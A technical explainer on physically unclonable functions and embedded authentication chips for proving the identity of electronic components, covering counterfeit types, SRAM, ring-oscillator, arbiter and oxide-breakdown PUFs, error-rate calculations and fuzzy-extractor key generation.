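# Physically unclonable functions and embedded authentication chips for proving the identity of electronic components

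## What proving a component's identity requires

A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a physical structure whose measured response depends on uncontrolled manufacturing variation and so differs from one copy to the next. The variation may lie in a chip's memory cells, the speed of its circuits or the texture of its package. Engineers use PUFs to tell apart components made to the same design on the same production line, and to produce secret keys unique to each chip. A tiny authentication chip inside the package is another way to identify a component. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, set out to develop one in its SHIELD program.

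A buyer who receives a tray of chips must decide whether they are the ones the maker shipped. Checking that the chips work isn't enough. ERAI, a private organisation that collects reports of bad components, listed 748 suspect or nonconforming parts in 2025. According to Akhoundov in ERAI's *2025 Annual Report*, 24% of the suspected counterfeits passed electrical testing and 12% failed it. The true pass rate is probably higher, because people who file reports often leave out the tests a part passed. Avoiding discontinued parts, the traditional target of counterfeiters, isn't enough either, because 36% of the reported parts were still in production.

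### The ways a part can be false

A chip can be counterfeit even if the named manufacturer made its silicon. The procurement clause for US defence contractors, *Contractor Counterfeit Electronic Part Detection and Avoidance System* (2023), defines counterfeit parts to include used parts sold as new and parts with a false grade, serial number, lot number or date code. Analog Devices' *Counterfeit ICs* (2012) reports that customers wrote in at least weekly about Maxim chips that had stopped working properly, and that in almost every case the chip was not a genuine Maxim part. Most were other devices with new markings, in the same package that Maxim uses. Occasionally the die (the piece of silicon inside) was Maxim's, but of a lower grade than marked.

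Before chips leave the factory, the maker can measure an individual trait of every good one and keep the result. This first trusted measurement is called enrolment. The buyer later measures the chip again and checks for a match. Whether this check catches a counterfeit depends on how the part became counterfeit. The kinds of counterfeit below draw on the taxonomy in *Anti-Counterfeit Techniques* (Guin, Forte and Tehranipoor, 2013) and the list in *Tiny, Cheap, Foolproof* (2014), DARPA's announcement of SHIELD.

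| Kind | What happened | Result of an identity check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recycled | Someone took a used chip off an old board and sold it as new | Matches, unless the record shows an earlier sale or use |
| Remarked | Someone sanded off the marking and printed a better grade or later date | Exposed if the record includes the true grade and date |
| Failed in test | A reject reached the market | No match, if enrolment comes after the last test |
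| Overproduced | The factory made more chips than its contract allowed and sold the extras | No match, if the factory cannot add records |
| Cloned | Someone copied the design by reverse engineering or theft | No match |
| Swapped | Another genuine chip took the place of the right one | Exposed only if the buyer checks for one particular unit |

Most of the entries are conditional, and the conditions concern record-keeping more than physics. They also help explain an apparent disagreement in the literature. In 2013 Guin, Forte and Tehranipoor listed remarked parts among those that PUFs can detect, while Guin, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Counterfeit Integrated Circuits*, credited PUFs with detecting only cloned and overproduced parts. Both can be right. A fingerprint alone shows that the maker enrolled the chip, which is also true of a commercial-grade chip with a military marking. A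 PUF can expose that fraud only if the database also records the chip's grade.

A recycled chip is the same chip the maker enrolled, so its fingerprint should still match. Recycled and remarked parts together made up more than 80% of reported counterfeits, according to a 2010 figure that both papers repeat. To detect recycling, the buyer needs either a record of where the chip has been or a measure of its wear. Guin and colleagues describe an on-chip sensor that measures wear using an oscillator whose frequency shifts with use relative to a reference on the same chip.

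The taxonomy also includes forged paperwork and tampering. An identity check does not protect against a backdoor that someone added to the design before fabrication, since every chip the maker enrols will contain it.

### Where an identity can live

The cheapest way to identify a chip is to print a serial number on its package, but anyone who can remark a chip can also print a number. The maker can instead store the number inside the chip, in fuses that are burned once. Sanding the package doesn't remove this electronic chip ID, but a counterfeiter can still copy it. Guin and colleagues rate it low on tamper resistance because it never changes and anyone can read it. A buyer who finds the same number in two chips knows that at least one is counterfeit, but not which one.

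Gassend, Clarke and colleagues (2002) note in *Silicon Physical Random Functions* that an embedded identifier can identify a chip but cannot authenticate it. Authentication requires something a copyist can't simply read, conventionally a secret key stored in fuses or memory. The buyer's system sends a fresh random number, the chip encrypts or signs it with the key, and the system checks the result. The key never leaves the chip, so an eavesdropper learns nothing of lasting use.

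The proof of identity then depends on the key staying secret. An attacker may remove the package and the upper layers of the chip to read the key, or infer it from the power the chip draws while it computes. An attacker who obtains the key once can make any number of chips that authenticate exactly as the original does. Gassend and colleagues considered strong protection against such attacks expensive and difficult, and proposed measuring the chip instead of writing a secret into it.

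Nobody has to choose or program a measured trait, or keep it in memory while the power is off. Van der Leest and Tuyls, who worked at the PUF vendor Intrinsic-ID, stress in *Anti-Counterfeiting with Hardware Intrinsic Security* that a key the chip derives from a PUF exists only while the chip needs it. During that time, though, an attacker who watches the power supply at the right moment faces much the same target as with a stored key. PUF readings are also noisy, whereas fuses give the same bits every time. In comparing methods, Guin and colleagues rated the readable chip ID high for reliability and low for tamper resistance, and the PUF medium for reliability and high for tamper resistance.

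### Challenges and responses

The input to a PUF is called a challenge, the output is called a response, and together they form a challenge-response pair. In a memory PUF, the challenge is a range of addresses, and the response is the pattern of ones and zeros in the cells at those addresses at power-up. In a delay PUF, the challenge sets a signal's route through the circuit, and the response depends on how fast the signal travels.

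The scheme of Gassend and colleagues enrols a new chip by applying many challenges to it and storing each challenge and its response as a pair in a database. Later, the verifier (the person or server that decides whether a part is the enrolled one) sends the chip a stored challenge and compares the response with the stored one. Each pair can be used only once, because anyone listening to the exchange then has it too. The database must stay secret for the same reason. When the pairs run out, someone must bring the chip back to the authority for a new set.

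This works only if the PUF has far more challenges than an attacker can try. *DUFT* (2026), a paper on memory PUFs, follows earlier work in separating strong PUFs from weak ones by their number of challenge-response pairs. A strong PUF has too many challenges for an attacker to record all the answers. For example, a delay circuit with 64 switching stages accepts 2⁶⁴ challenges, which would take over half a million years to try at a million a second. A weak PUF has few challenges, sometimes only one. Memory PUFs, which *Using Preformed Resistive Random Access Memory to Create a Strong Physically Unclonable Function* (2025) notes are the kind most commonly available, are weak, so anyone who reads the whole memory once can imitate it from then on. *Synthesis of a Semiconducting 2D Material for Novel Strong PUFs* (2023) points out that the responses of a weak PUF must therefore stay hidden. They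 must be hidden even from a person who holds the device, usually by keeping the response inside the chip and turning it into a key there.

"Strong" is an unfortunate term because it refers to the number of challenges, not to how hard the answers are to guess. In *A Formal Foundation for the Security Features of Physical Functions*, Armknecht, Maes and colleagues object that it also conflicts with ordinary cryptographic usage, where "weak" and "strong" describe whether an attacker may choose queries based on earlier answers. They add that nobody had offered a practical way to show that a given device has the exponential behaviour the definition requires.

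The idea predates these terms. Pappu's work at MIT in 2001 and 2002 used transparent tokens full of light-scattering particles, which turn a laser beam into a speckle pattern unique to each token. Gassend and colleagues applied the principle to ordinary silicon in 2002 by timing identically designed loops on different chips. They called the result a physical random function but abbreviated it PUF, for "physical unclonable function", partly to avoid confusion with cryptographic pseudo-random functions. In 2007 two groups, one led by Guajardo and the other by Holcomb, showed that the start-up values of SRAM, a common type of on-chip memory, could serve as a fingerprint.

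### How different is different enough

Because responses are noisy, the verifier must count differing bits rather than require an exact match. If a chip answers a challenge with 10110010 at enrolment and 10110110 a week later, one bit in eight has changed, so the within-chip distance is 12.5%. A second chip of the same design answers the same challenge with 00101011, which differs from the first chip's enrolled response in four bits, so the between-chip distance is 50%. Many papers, including *A Survey on Physical Unclonable Function (PUF)-based Security Solutions for Internet of Things* (2019), call these the intra-distance and inter-distance. The within-chip distance from the enrolled response is also the bit error rate.

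The ideal distance between two chips' responses is 50%, meaning that half their bits differ. A distance near 100% would be as bad as one near zero, because an attacker could flip every bit of one chip's response to get the other's.

Eight bits are too few to identify a chip reliably. If the verifier tolerates one wrong bit, it will accept 9 of the 256 possible responses, so an unrelated chip will pass about 3.5% of the time. With 64 bits and up to eight wrong bits allowed, the chance drops to about three in ten billion, provided the bits are independent and evenly split between ones and zeros.

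In real memories, the between-chip distance is much larger than the within-chip distance. For SRAM, Guajardo's group measured an average within-chip distance of 3.57% under normal conditions, rising to as much as 12% under large environmental changes, and a between-chip distance of 49.97%. Holcomb's group measured a between-chip distance of only about 40%. Armknecht and colleagues, who report both results, attribute the between-chip figure to the design of the memory cell, which is a reason to measure the part in question rather than rely on a published figure.

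### Three properties, and a name that promises too much

The two distances are averages over whichever chips someone measured, and they don't account for an attacker. Armknecht and colleagues wanted definitions that a cryptographer could use in a proof and an engineer could check in the lab, and they chose robustness, unclonability and unpredictability. They apply all three to the PUF together with its error correction, since users deal with the combination. In their running example, the error correction is a fuzzy extractor, which uses public helper data from enrolment to turn a noisy response into the same secret key each time.

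Robustness is the probability that a later reading reproduces the output of enrolment. For a challenge x,

ρ(x) = Pr[later output for x = enrolled output for x].

Industrial products need to fail no more than once in a million to a billion readings, a reliability of at least 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁹. An SRAM with 12% of its bits wrong falls far short of this without error correction.

Unclonability takes more care, because a noisy device doesn't even match itself perfectly. The definition therefore uses robustness as its yardstick. A second device is a δ-clone of the first if, for every challenge that matters in the application,

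Pr[second device gives the first one's enrolled output for x] ≥ δ · ρ(x).

At δ = 1, the copy is as good as the original. A design is cloning-resistant to degree (γ, δ, q) if an adversary allowed q attempts has a probability of at most γ of obtaining a δ-clone. The adversary may try to copy a given chip (selective cloning) or to obtain any two chips that match (existential cloning).

One estimate for an honest manufacturer assumes 255-bit SRAM responses, a cautious 40% difference between chips and a 12% bit error rate. The probability that two chips are so alike that one reproduces the other's output 11% of the time is then 2.66 × 10⁻¹². Someone who wanted such a match for one particular chip would have to make nearly 400 billion chips. Finding a matching pair somewhere in a production run is far easier, because a run of a billion chips contains about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, and more than a million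 of them would be that close on a single response. A scheme for large volumes therefore has to read several responses from each chip.

Unpredictability means that an attacker who has seen some outputs cannot guess a new one with more than a stated probability. The attacker may have seen one chip answer many challenges, which is the danger for a strong PUF, or many chips answer the same challenge, which matters when each chip derives its key from a fixed part of its memory. Unpredictability conflicts with robustness because the helper data used to correct errors also reveals information about the response. In the SRAM example, the helper data needed to correct 12% errors leaves only about 10 bits for the attacker to guess in a 255-bit response, so a 128-bit key takes 13 such responses.

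No comparable calculation exists for a manufacturer who is trying to cheat. Armknecht and colleagues say it is often impossible to account for everything such an adversary might be able to do. They suggest rating a PUF by the resources needed for the best known attack, as cryptographers do with block ciphers. A better attack can suddenly lower that rating, so "unclonable" is an aim that each design has to be tested against. In 2002, Gassend and colleagues foresaw two ways to fake a chip: fabricate huge numbers and search for a match, or build a "virtual counterfeit", a software model that predicts the responses. They argued that the model would be very hard to build because it would need nearly exact delays for every wire and device, with errors of no more than 0.01%. By 2004, a team including Gassend and two of the same co-authors had found that a relatively small number of challenge-response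 pairs was enough to predict simple delay PUFs with great accuracy. In 2010, Rührmair's group did the same for more elaborate ones.

A software model of a PUF isn't a clone under the formal definition, which covers only physical copies, so a PUF can be physically unclonable and still be imitated by a program. A buyer therefore has several claims to test separately. Van der Leest and Tuyls write in one sentence that a device's physical properties cannot be copied, and in the next that making a device with a chosen fingerprint would be very hard, expensive and not economically viable. The second claim is easier to defend, and it depends on what the part is worth to the person copying it.

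## Sources of identity inside a chip

Most silicon PUFs compare two parts of a circuit that the designer drew identically. Manufacturing leaves one of them slightly stronger or faster, and the output bit records which one. Herder, Yu and colleagues (2014) explain in *Physical Unclonable Functions and Applications* that a comparison works better than an absolute measurement because heat or a change in supply voltage affects both parts about equally, so most of the effect cancels. Random electrical noise does not cancel, so when the two parts are nearly equal, it can change the bit from one reading to the next.

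### SRAM start-up

An inverter is a circuit that outputs 0 when its input is 1, and 1 when its input is 0. An SRAM cell stores a bit in two inverters, each feeding its output to the other's input. If the first outputs 1, the second outputs 0, which keeps the first at 1. The opposite state is just as stable. The standard cell has six transistors, four in the inverters and two that connect the cell to the wires for reading and writing.

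With the power off, both outputs are at zero volts. According to Van der Leest and Tuyls, as the supply voltage rises, one transistor in each inverter begins to conduct and both outputs climb together towards a point of balance. Then one output gets slightly ahead. It turns on the transistor that pulls down the other output, the falling output pushes the first one higher, and the cell locks into one of its two states. Which output gets ahead depends mainly on small differences in threshold voltage, the voltage at which a transistor starts to conduct.

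The point of balance in an SRAM cell is an unstable equilibrium, and *Estimation during Design Phases of Suitable SRAM Cells for PUF Applications* (2024) notes that its position varies from cell to cell with the mismatch. In a badly matched cell, it lies so far to one side that ordinary noise rarely changes the result, whereas noise can tip a well-matched cell either way.

Torrens, Alheyasat and colleagues switched a memory of 16,384 cells off and on 1,000 times and counted how often each cell started at 1 (*SRAM-Based PUF Reliability Prediction Using Cell-Imbalance Characterization in the State Space Diagram*, 2022). About 92% of the cells started the same way in more than roughly nine power-ups out of ten, and the other 8% had no clear preference. The proportions were nearly the same from one memory to another, but which cells preferred 1 varied, with no visible spatial pattern. An attacker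 who knows the statistics of the design therefore doesn't know which values the cells in a particular chip prefer.

Memory designers want this cell balanced so that it holds its data more securely, while PUF designers want it unbalanced so that it gives a steadier fingerprint. An early team led by Su designed a symmetric cell specifically for identification, and about 4% of its cells still had too little mismatch to favour either value. Holcomb's group got about the same stability from the ordinary memory in products such as the MSP430 microcontroller, so Herder and colleagues conclude that the custom cell hadn't improved stability much.

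The ordinary memory's cells leaned towards 1, which made their pattern easier to guess. Holcomb's group estimated that 512 bytes, or 4,096 cells, contained only about 200 bits of min-entropy, a measure based on an attacker's chance of guessing the whole pattern in one try. That is about one bit for every 20 cells. The group hashed the block down to 128 bits.

SRAM is attractive because most digital chips already contain it, so software alone can turn a finished product into a PUF. The software has to read the cells before anything writes to them, and each new reading requires switching the memory off and on again. *Physical and Mechatronic Security, Technologies and Future Trends for Vehicular Environment* (2018) points out that not every application can allow this. It also notes that FPGAs, chips whose logic the user configures after manufacture, reset their usable memory to all zeros at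 power-up. This erases the pattern, so an SRAM PUF on an FPGA needs a dedicated memory block that the manufacturer has built in.

### Ring oscillators

A ring oscillator is a loop with an odd number of inverters. A signal comes back inverted after each lap, so the loop can't settle and its output keeps switching between 0 and 1. A full cycle takes two laps, so with five inverters that each take 20 picoseconds, it lasts 200 picoseconds, and a counter attached to the loop reaches 5,000 in a microsecond. A second loop whose inverters are 1% slower reaches about 4,950. The circuit compares the two counts and outputs 1 if the first is higher and 0 otherwise.

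With n loops, a designer can choose from n(n − 1)/2 pairs, but the comparisons aren't independent. If loop A is faster than B, and B is faster than C, then A must be faster than C. Three loops allow three comparisons and seemingly eight patterns of answers, but only six of those patterns can occur, one for each order from fastest to slowest. In general, n loops have n! possible orders. The most that any set of comparisons can yield is

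log₂(n!) independent bits.

With n = 35 loops, there are 595 pairwise comparisons but at most about 133 independent bits. Thirty-five is the smallest number of loops whose order could supply a 128-bit key, since 34 loops give only 127.8 bits. These bit counts assume that every order is equally likely. If one loop has longer wires than the rest, it will tend to be slow on every chip, and the true number of bits will be lower.

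The simplest way to avoid dependent answers is to use each loop in only one pair. With this method, 35 loops yield 17 bits, and 128 bits require 256 loops. At enrolment, some designs keep only the pairs whose frequencies are far apart, because noise seldom changes which loop in such a pair is faster. This further reduces the number of bits available.

Counting oscillations also takes time and circuitry. *Physically unclonable function using initial waveform of ring oscillators* (2017) estimates that a conventional design producing 128 bits needs about 3,240 transistors, 960 of them in the counters, and at least 2,048 clock cycles. But the design needs only ordinary logic, which every FPGA has. In 2017, Wild described the ring oscillator as the most popular PUF for generating keys on FPGAs, although it is larger than an SRAM PUF.

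Yu and Devadas built a version that compares sums instead of single loops. A challenge assigns the loops in each bank to an upper or a lower group, and the response is the sign of the difference between the two totals. The larger the difference, the more reliable the bit. An arbiter PUF also adds up many small differences, but in a single pass of a signal and without counters.

### The arbiter PUF and its linear model

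In an arbiter PUF, a rising signal splits in two and the copies race along an upper and a lower track through a series of stages. At each stage, one bit of the challenge determines whether the signals go straight on or swap tracks. A latch at the end, called the arbiter, outputs a bit that depends on which signal arrives first. The designer gives both tracks the same length, so the winner depends on manufacturing variation and the route set by the challenge.

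A short calculation gives the response to any challenge. Let Δᵢ be the lead, in picoseconds, of the upper signal over the lower one after stage i. Write the challenge bit cᵢ as +1 for straight and −1 for crossed. In the simplest model, stage i changes the lead by a fixed amount wᵢ and then swaps the signals if its bit is −1. A swap turns a lead into a deficit of the same size, so

Δᵢ = cᵢ(Δᵢ₋₁ + wᵢ), starting from Δ₀ = 0.

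For three stages this gives

Δ₁ = c₁w₁

Δ₂ = c₁c₂w₁ + c₂w₂

Δ₃ = c₁c₂c₃w₁ + c₂c₃w₂ + c₃w₃.

Each later crossing reverses whatever lead has built up by then, which is why the first stage's weight picks up all three bits. If xᵢ stands for the product of the challenge bits from stage i to the last stage, the response of an N-stage PUF is

r = sign(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N).

Fei, Hu and colleagues (2026) use this form in *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks*. A response of +1 means the upper signal won, and −1 means the lower one did.

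Take a chip with three stages whose weights are w₁ = +4, w₂ = −3 and w₃ = +2 picoseconds, and apply the challenge (+1, −1, −1). The first stage gives the upper signal a lead of 4. The second takes away 3, leaving 1, and then swaps the signals, so the lead becomes −1. The third adds 2, making it +1, and swaps again. The upper signal finishes 1 picosecond behind. The formula gives the same result without following the race:

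| Challenge (c₁, c₂, c₃) | (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Final lead in picoseconds | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (+1, −1, −1) | (+1, +1, −1) | 4 − 3 − 2 = −1 | −1 |
| (−1, −1, −1) | (−1, +1, −1) | −4 − 3 − 2 = −9 | −1 |
| (+1, −1, +1) | (−1, −1, +1) | −4 + 3 + 2 = +1 | +1 |

The first and second challenges produce the same response, but the first does so less reliably. In *APUF-SNG*, Williams, Moghadam and colleagues (2026) add random noise to the lead, Δ, and find that the probability of a +1 is Φ(Δ/σ), where σ is the typical size of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 1 picosecond, the chip answers the first challenge with −1 only 84% of the time, and the second practically always. Most designers avoid such near-ties, but Williams and colleagues look for them because repeating one produces random bits whose probability of being +1 the designer can choose.

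The third challenge is the first with its last bit flipped. Flipping that bit changes the sign of every x, which in this model always reverses the response, so anyone who knows the response to one of these challenges can predict the response to the other.

Real stages aren't quite so tidy, because the straight and crossed wires have different delays. Suppose stage i changes the lead by aᵢ when straight and by bᵢ when crossed. Then

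Δᵢ = cᵢΔᵢ₋₁ + cᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)/2 + (aᵢ + bᵢ)/2.

The last term doesn't depend on the stage's own bit. It becomes part of the next stage's weight, so wᵢ = (aᵢ − bᵢ + aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ₋₁)/2 from the second stage onward. *Set-based Obfuscation for Strong PUFs against Machine Learning Attacks* (2018) likewise builds its weights from the delays of neighbouring stages. The last stage leaves a constant, in which Williams and colleagues include any unevenness in the arbiter. The sum therefore has N + 1 weights, with the last x always equal to 1. The constant weakens the mirror effect, but with 64 stages and weights of equal spread, flipping the last bit still reverses about 92% of responses.

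A 64-stage arbiter PUF has 2⁶⁴ possible challenges, but only 65 numbers determine all its responses. An attacker who estimates those numbers from observed challenge-response pairs can predict the remaining responses, which is why simple delay PUFs proved easy to imitate.

The circuit is small: Stangherlin, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Design Exploration and Security Assessment of PUF-on-PUF Implementations* that their 64-stage version occupies 378 square micrometres in a 65-nanometre process, about as much as 263 simple logic gates. They drew the layout by hand to give both tracks identical wiring. Each race produces only one bit, so a longer response takes several arbiters or several races. Herder and colleagues describe a radio-frequency identification chip that used several races. A shift register expanded one 64-bit challenge into a sequence of challenges, and the same arbiter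 produced a bit for each in turn. The PUF and register together took less than 0.02 square millimetres in a much older 180-nanometre process.

On an FPGA, the designer has to use the existing wires. According to *A Novel FPGA Delay Structure to Improve Ease of Implementation* (2026), a common solution is to run the two tracks in parallel without crossing them. The challenge bit selects one of two delays within each track. Because the tracks never swap, a stage's contribution depends only on its own bit, and xᵢ is cᵢ. The model is still linear. Any mismatch in the fixed wiring adds a constant to the lead, and if that constant is large, most challenges will give the same answer.

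### XOR arbiter PUFs

An XOR arbiter PUF applies the same challenge to k separate arbiter PUFs and combines their responses into one bit with the XOR operation. For two responses, XOR tells whether they differ. With more, it tells whether the number of 1s is odd. When responses are written as +1 and −1, XOR amounts to multiplication, so the formula becomes

r = sign(S₁ × S₂ × … × S_k),

where each S is the weighted sum for one of the arbiters. For k = 2, multiplying out the brackets produces terms that contain x₁x₂, x₁x₃ and so on. A single weighted sum of the x's can no longer reproduce the response. *Breaking XOR Arbiter PUFs with Chosen Challenge Attack* (2023) recalls that researchers generally expected the difficulty of modelling to grow exponentially with k, until an attack that exploits unreliable responses upset that belief.

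Adding arbiters also multiplies the noise. One wrong response flips the final bit, two wrong responses cancel, and so the output is wrong whenever an odd number of arbiters are. If each arbiter errs independently with probability p, the combined error rate is

(1 − (1 − 2p)ᵏ)/2.

At p = 5%, four arbiters give an error rate of 17% and eight give 28%. The verifier must then tolerate more wrong bits, which also helps an attacker with an imperfect model. In 2014, Herder and colleagues identified an open problem: how to make modelling exponentially harder without making stability exponentially worse.

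### Patterns that form once and stay

Oxide-breakdown PUFs make their comparison once and record the result as permanent damage, whereas SRAM cells, ring oscillators and arbiters repeat theirs at every reading. The gate of a transistor sits on a very thin insulating layer of oxide. Too high a voltage creates defects in this layer until they form a conducting path through it. Wang, Yona and colleagues (2018) found in *Implementation and Analysis of Stable PUFs Using Gate Oxide Breakdown* that a broken oxide had at most a hundredth of the resistance of an intact one. This difference is large compared with the slight mismatch in an SRAM cell, so noise, heat and voltage changes rarely flip the bit.

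Wang and colleagues applied 5.5 volts for ten seconds to 24 individual transistors on each of 99 test chips, made on a process whose normal supply is 1 volt. Between 50% and 65% of the transistors broke down, depending on their design. They also tried using the plasma from manufacturing to damage the transistors, by attaching oversized pieces of metal that collect charge. This needs no extra step after manufacture, but most of those designs broke down in only a few per cent of cases, so the resulting bit would nearly always be 0 and of little use. For one of the designs, they proposed combining 11 transistors and outputting 1 if any had broken down, which would make 0 and 1 roughly equally likely.

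Commercial designs avoid that calibration by stressing transistors in pairs, a method Saraza-Canflanca, Fodor and colleagues describe in *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Oxide-Breakdown-Based PUF*. The circuit applies the same high voltage to two identical transistors until the gate oxide of one breaks down. The current through the broken oxide lowers the voltage on the other transistor, which therefore survives. Whichever transistor broke sets the bit, and the circuit later reads it by comparing the currents through the two gates. Because only one transistor in each pair breaks, ones and zeros balance as long as neither side is inherently more likely to break.

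The best-known product of this kind is NeoPUF, from PUFsecurity and its parent company eMemory. PUFsecurity's *Quantum Tunneling PUF* (2021) traces it to an experiment with two oxide capacitors in parallel. Only one ever carried a significant current, and it was the left as often as the right. The company's *PUF Series 3* attributes the outcome to defects already present in the oxide. The layer with more defects deteriorates faster, and the process stops when the current through it reaches a set level. The company says only temperatures above 600 °C can alter the pattern afterwards. In conference slides, it also claims that the design has a bit error rate of zero and needs neither error correction nor helper data.

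Doing without error correction saves a lot of chip area. Wang and colleagues estimate that, in a 65-nanometre process, each bit takes about 4 square micrometres and the on-chip charge pump that supplies the high voltage takes 12,200. A 128-bit pattern would therefore take about 12,700 square micrometres. They estimate 54,000 square micrometres for the error-correction circuit of a noisy SRAM PUF, although that figure assumes 15% errors and a particular code that extracts only 19 bits from 511 cells.

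Like the burned fuses it competes with, this kind of PUF needs a forming step before enrolment, and the result remains in the silicon when the power is off. Unlike with a fuse, nobody chooses the value, so a factory can't write the same one into two chips. An SRAM pattern exists only while the memory has power, although the mismatch that produces it is always there. A permanent pattern gives an attacker something to look for in a chip that isn't running. PUFsecurity maintains that no physical method can detect the difference between the two oxides, but Saraza-Canflanca and colleagues read the bits of a related design with an electron microscope.

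### PUFs in commercial products

In 2017, Wild named Microsemi's SmartFusion chips, which combine an FPGA with a processor, and NXP's SmartMX2 security chips as products with built-in SRAM PUFs. NeoPUF is sold as a circuit design that other companies include in their own chips. PUFrt, a circuit block announced on Design & Reuse, combines NeoPUF with one-time programmable memory for storing keys. PUFsecurity says NeoPUF is proven in many processes at the major foundries, so it may be inside chips sold under other companies' names.

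All of these are weak PUFs, so a buyer who wants to check identity sees only what the chip computes with its key.

The table below compares the designs. The areas come from different processes and include different supporting circuits, so they are good only for rough comparisons.

| Source of bits | Area | Can it use existing circuitry? | Number of challenges | Suited to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
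| SRAM start-up | None for the cells if the chip has usable memory; error correction is extra | Yes, if the memory isn't reset at power-up | One per block of addresses | Keys, including in chips already on the market |
| Ring oscillators | About 3,240 transistors for 128 bits, plus error correction | On an FPGA, in the configurable logic | n(n − 1)/2 pairs | Keys on FPGAs |
| Arbiter, 64 stages | 378 µm² at 65 nm | On an FPGA, with carefully matched wiring | 2⁶⁴ | Cheap authentication where attackers see few responses |
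| XOR of eight such arbiters | About 3,000 µm² at 65 nm | As for a single arbiter | 2⁶⁴ | Authentication that must resist simple modelling and can tolerate more errors |
| Oxide breakdown | 4 µm² per bit at 65 nm, plus 12,200 µm² for a charge pump | No, the designer must include it from the start | One per block of addresses | Keys in new chips, with little or no error correction |

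## Enrolment, matching and key extraction

A scheme can use a noisy response in two ways. In matching, the verifier stores the enrolled bits and accepts any later reading that is close enough to them. In key extraction, the chip corrects the errors itself, turns the result into a secret key and proves that it has the key. Matching needs very little circuitry on the chip, but the response has to leave the chip. Key extraction keeps the response inside but needs more cells and a decoder.

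### Matching against a stored reading

Suppose the maker reads 256 bits from each part at enrolment and files them under its serial number. The verifier later reads the part again, counts the bits that differ from the record and accepts the part if the count is no higher than a threshold t. Noise can push a genuine part over the threshold (a false rejection), and a different part can fall within it by chance (a false acceptance). Maes (2012), in *Physically Unclonable Functions*, calculates both risks from the binomial distribution. Let

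F(t; n, p) = Σ C(n, d) pᵈ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵈ, summed from d = 0 to t.

This is the probability that at most t of n independent bits differ, when each differs with probability p. Then

false rejection rate = 1 − F(t; n, within-chip distance)

false acceptance rate = F(t; n, between-chip distance).

With a within-chip distance of 10%, a genuine part differs from its record in about 26 of the 256 bits. With a between-chip distance of 50%, another part differs from that record in about 128. A threshold of 64 bits gives a false rejection rate of 1.5 × 10⁻¹² and a false acceptance rate of 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁶. Raising the threshold to 68 makes the two rates nearly equal, at 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁴. Engineers call this common value the equal error rate and use it to compare designs.

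If the part has lost its serial number, the verifier can search the whole database. With a million enrolled parts and a threshold of 64, the chance that an unknown part matches any of them is 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one in four billion, which is a million times higher than for one comparison.

These tiny figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If the within-chip distance rises to 20%, perhaps because the part is hot or old, the verifier will reject 2.1% of genuine readings. Correlation between bits also raises the error rates and is harder to notice. Suppose the cells come in groups of four that always read alike, so only 64 of the 256 bits are independent. The average distances are still 10% and 50%, but the false rejection rate rises to about one in 7,400 and the false acceptance rate to about one in 26,000. A search of a million records will then return about 39 wrong parts.

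The spread of the distances exposes the problem. Between chips with 256 independent bits, the number of differing bits has a standard deviation of 8. With the groups of four, it is 16. If s is the standard deviation as a fraction of the response length, the effective number of independent bits is roughly

p(1 − p)/s²,

where p is the average between-chip distance. Here that gives 0.25/(16/256)² = 64.

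Maes compared PUF designs using data from 192 test chips, including readings at extreme temperatures and supply voltages. For 64-bit responses, only a ring-oscillator PUF that compared loops in pairs achieved an equal error rate below one in a million. The rates for the SRAM and simple arbiter PUFs were below one in 10,000, while the rate for a PUF made of latches stayed above 10%. An XOR of two arbiters had a better between-chip distance than a single arbiter but performed significantly worse, because the XOR also added noise.

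Matching requires no cryptography on the component, but it exposes the response, which leaves a weak PUF open to replay attacks and a strong PUF open to modelling attacks.

### Turning a noisy reading into a key

A key with one wrong bit is useless, because ciphers are designed so that changing a single key bit scrambles the whole output. The chip therefore has to correct every error without keeping a readable copy of the right answer. A fuzzy extractor does this with helper data. *Fuzzy Extractors* (Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2008) also requires the key to stay nearly random to someone who has seen the helper data.

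The usual method uses an error-correcting code, a set of bit strings, called codewords, that differ from one another in enough places for a decoder to identify the original after a few bits have changed. A simple example is the 7-fold repetition code, whose only codewords are 0000000 and 1111111. The decoder takes a majority vote, which corrects up to three errors.

In the code-offset construction, the maker reads the response r at enrolment, picks a random codeword w and publishes the difference between them as helper data h:

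h = r ⊕ w

k = Hash(r).

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, bit by bit. In the field, the chip obtains a noisy reading r′ = r ⊕ e, where e has a 1 wherever a bit has flipped. It then computes

r′ ⊕ h = w ⊕ e, which the decoder corrects to w

r = h ⊕ w

k = Hash(r).

Suppose seven cells read 1011001 at enrolment and the maker picks the codeword 1111111. The helper data is their XOR, 0100110. Later the cells read 1010001, with one bit wrong. XOR with the helper data gives 1110111, the majority vote corrects this to 1111111, and another XOR with the helper data restores 1011001.

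Seven cells yield at most one secret bit, so a key needs many groups of seven. Majority votes also fail too often on their own. If 15% of cells are wrong, four or more out of seven will be wrong 1.2% of the time, and with 255 groups about three votes will fail at each reading. Designers therefore add a second code, such as a BCH code, which can correct several errors anywhere in a long string. The BCH(255,131) code encodes 131 bits as 255 and corrects up to 18 errors.

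To enrol a chip with both codes, the maker picks 131 random bits, encodes them as a 255-bit BCH codeword and repeats each bit seven times. The result is 1,785 bits long, and XOR with 1,785 cells produces the helper data. At each later reading, the chip takes 255 majority votes and passes the results to the BCH decoder. Delvaux, Gu and colleagues (2015), in *Helper Data Algorithms for PUF-Based Key Generation*, give the failure rate for such a pair of codes, which in this case is

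1 − F(18; 255, q), with q = 1 − F(3; 7, 0.15) = 0.0121.

The probability of failure is 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one failed key in 1.8 billion attempts. If the bit error rate rises to 20%, the chip fails about once in a thousand attempts. Delvaux and colleagues note that these calculations describe an average chip. Some chips have more unstable cells than others, so a manufacturer who promises a fixed failure rate must expect to discard some chips.

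Reading each cell many times at enrolment and recording the majority value can reduce failures. Delvaux (2017) finds in *Security Analysis of PUF-Based Key Generation and Entity Authentication* that, under a standard noise model, this lowers the later error rate to about 0.7 times the rate with a single enrolment reading. An error rate of 15% would fall to about 10.6%, and by the same formula the failure rate of the design above would fall to around 10⁻¹⁹. The extra readings take time on the factory tester but no space on the chip.

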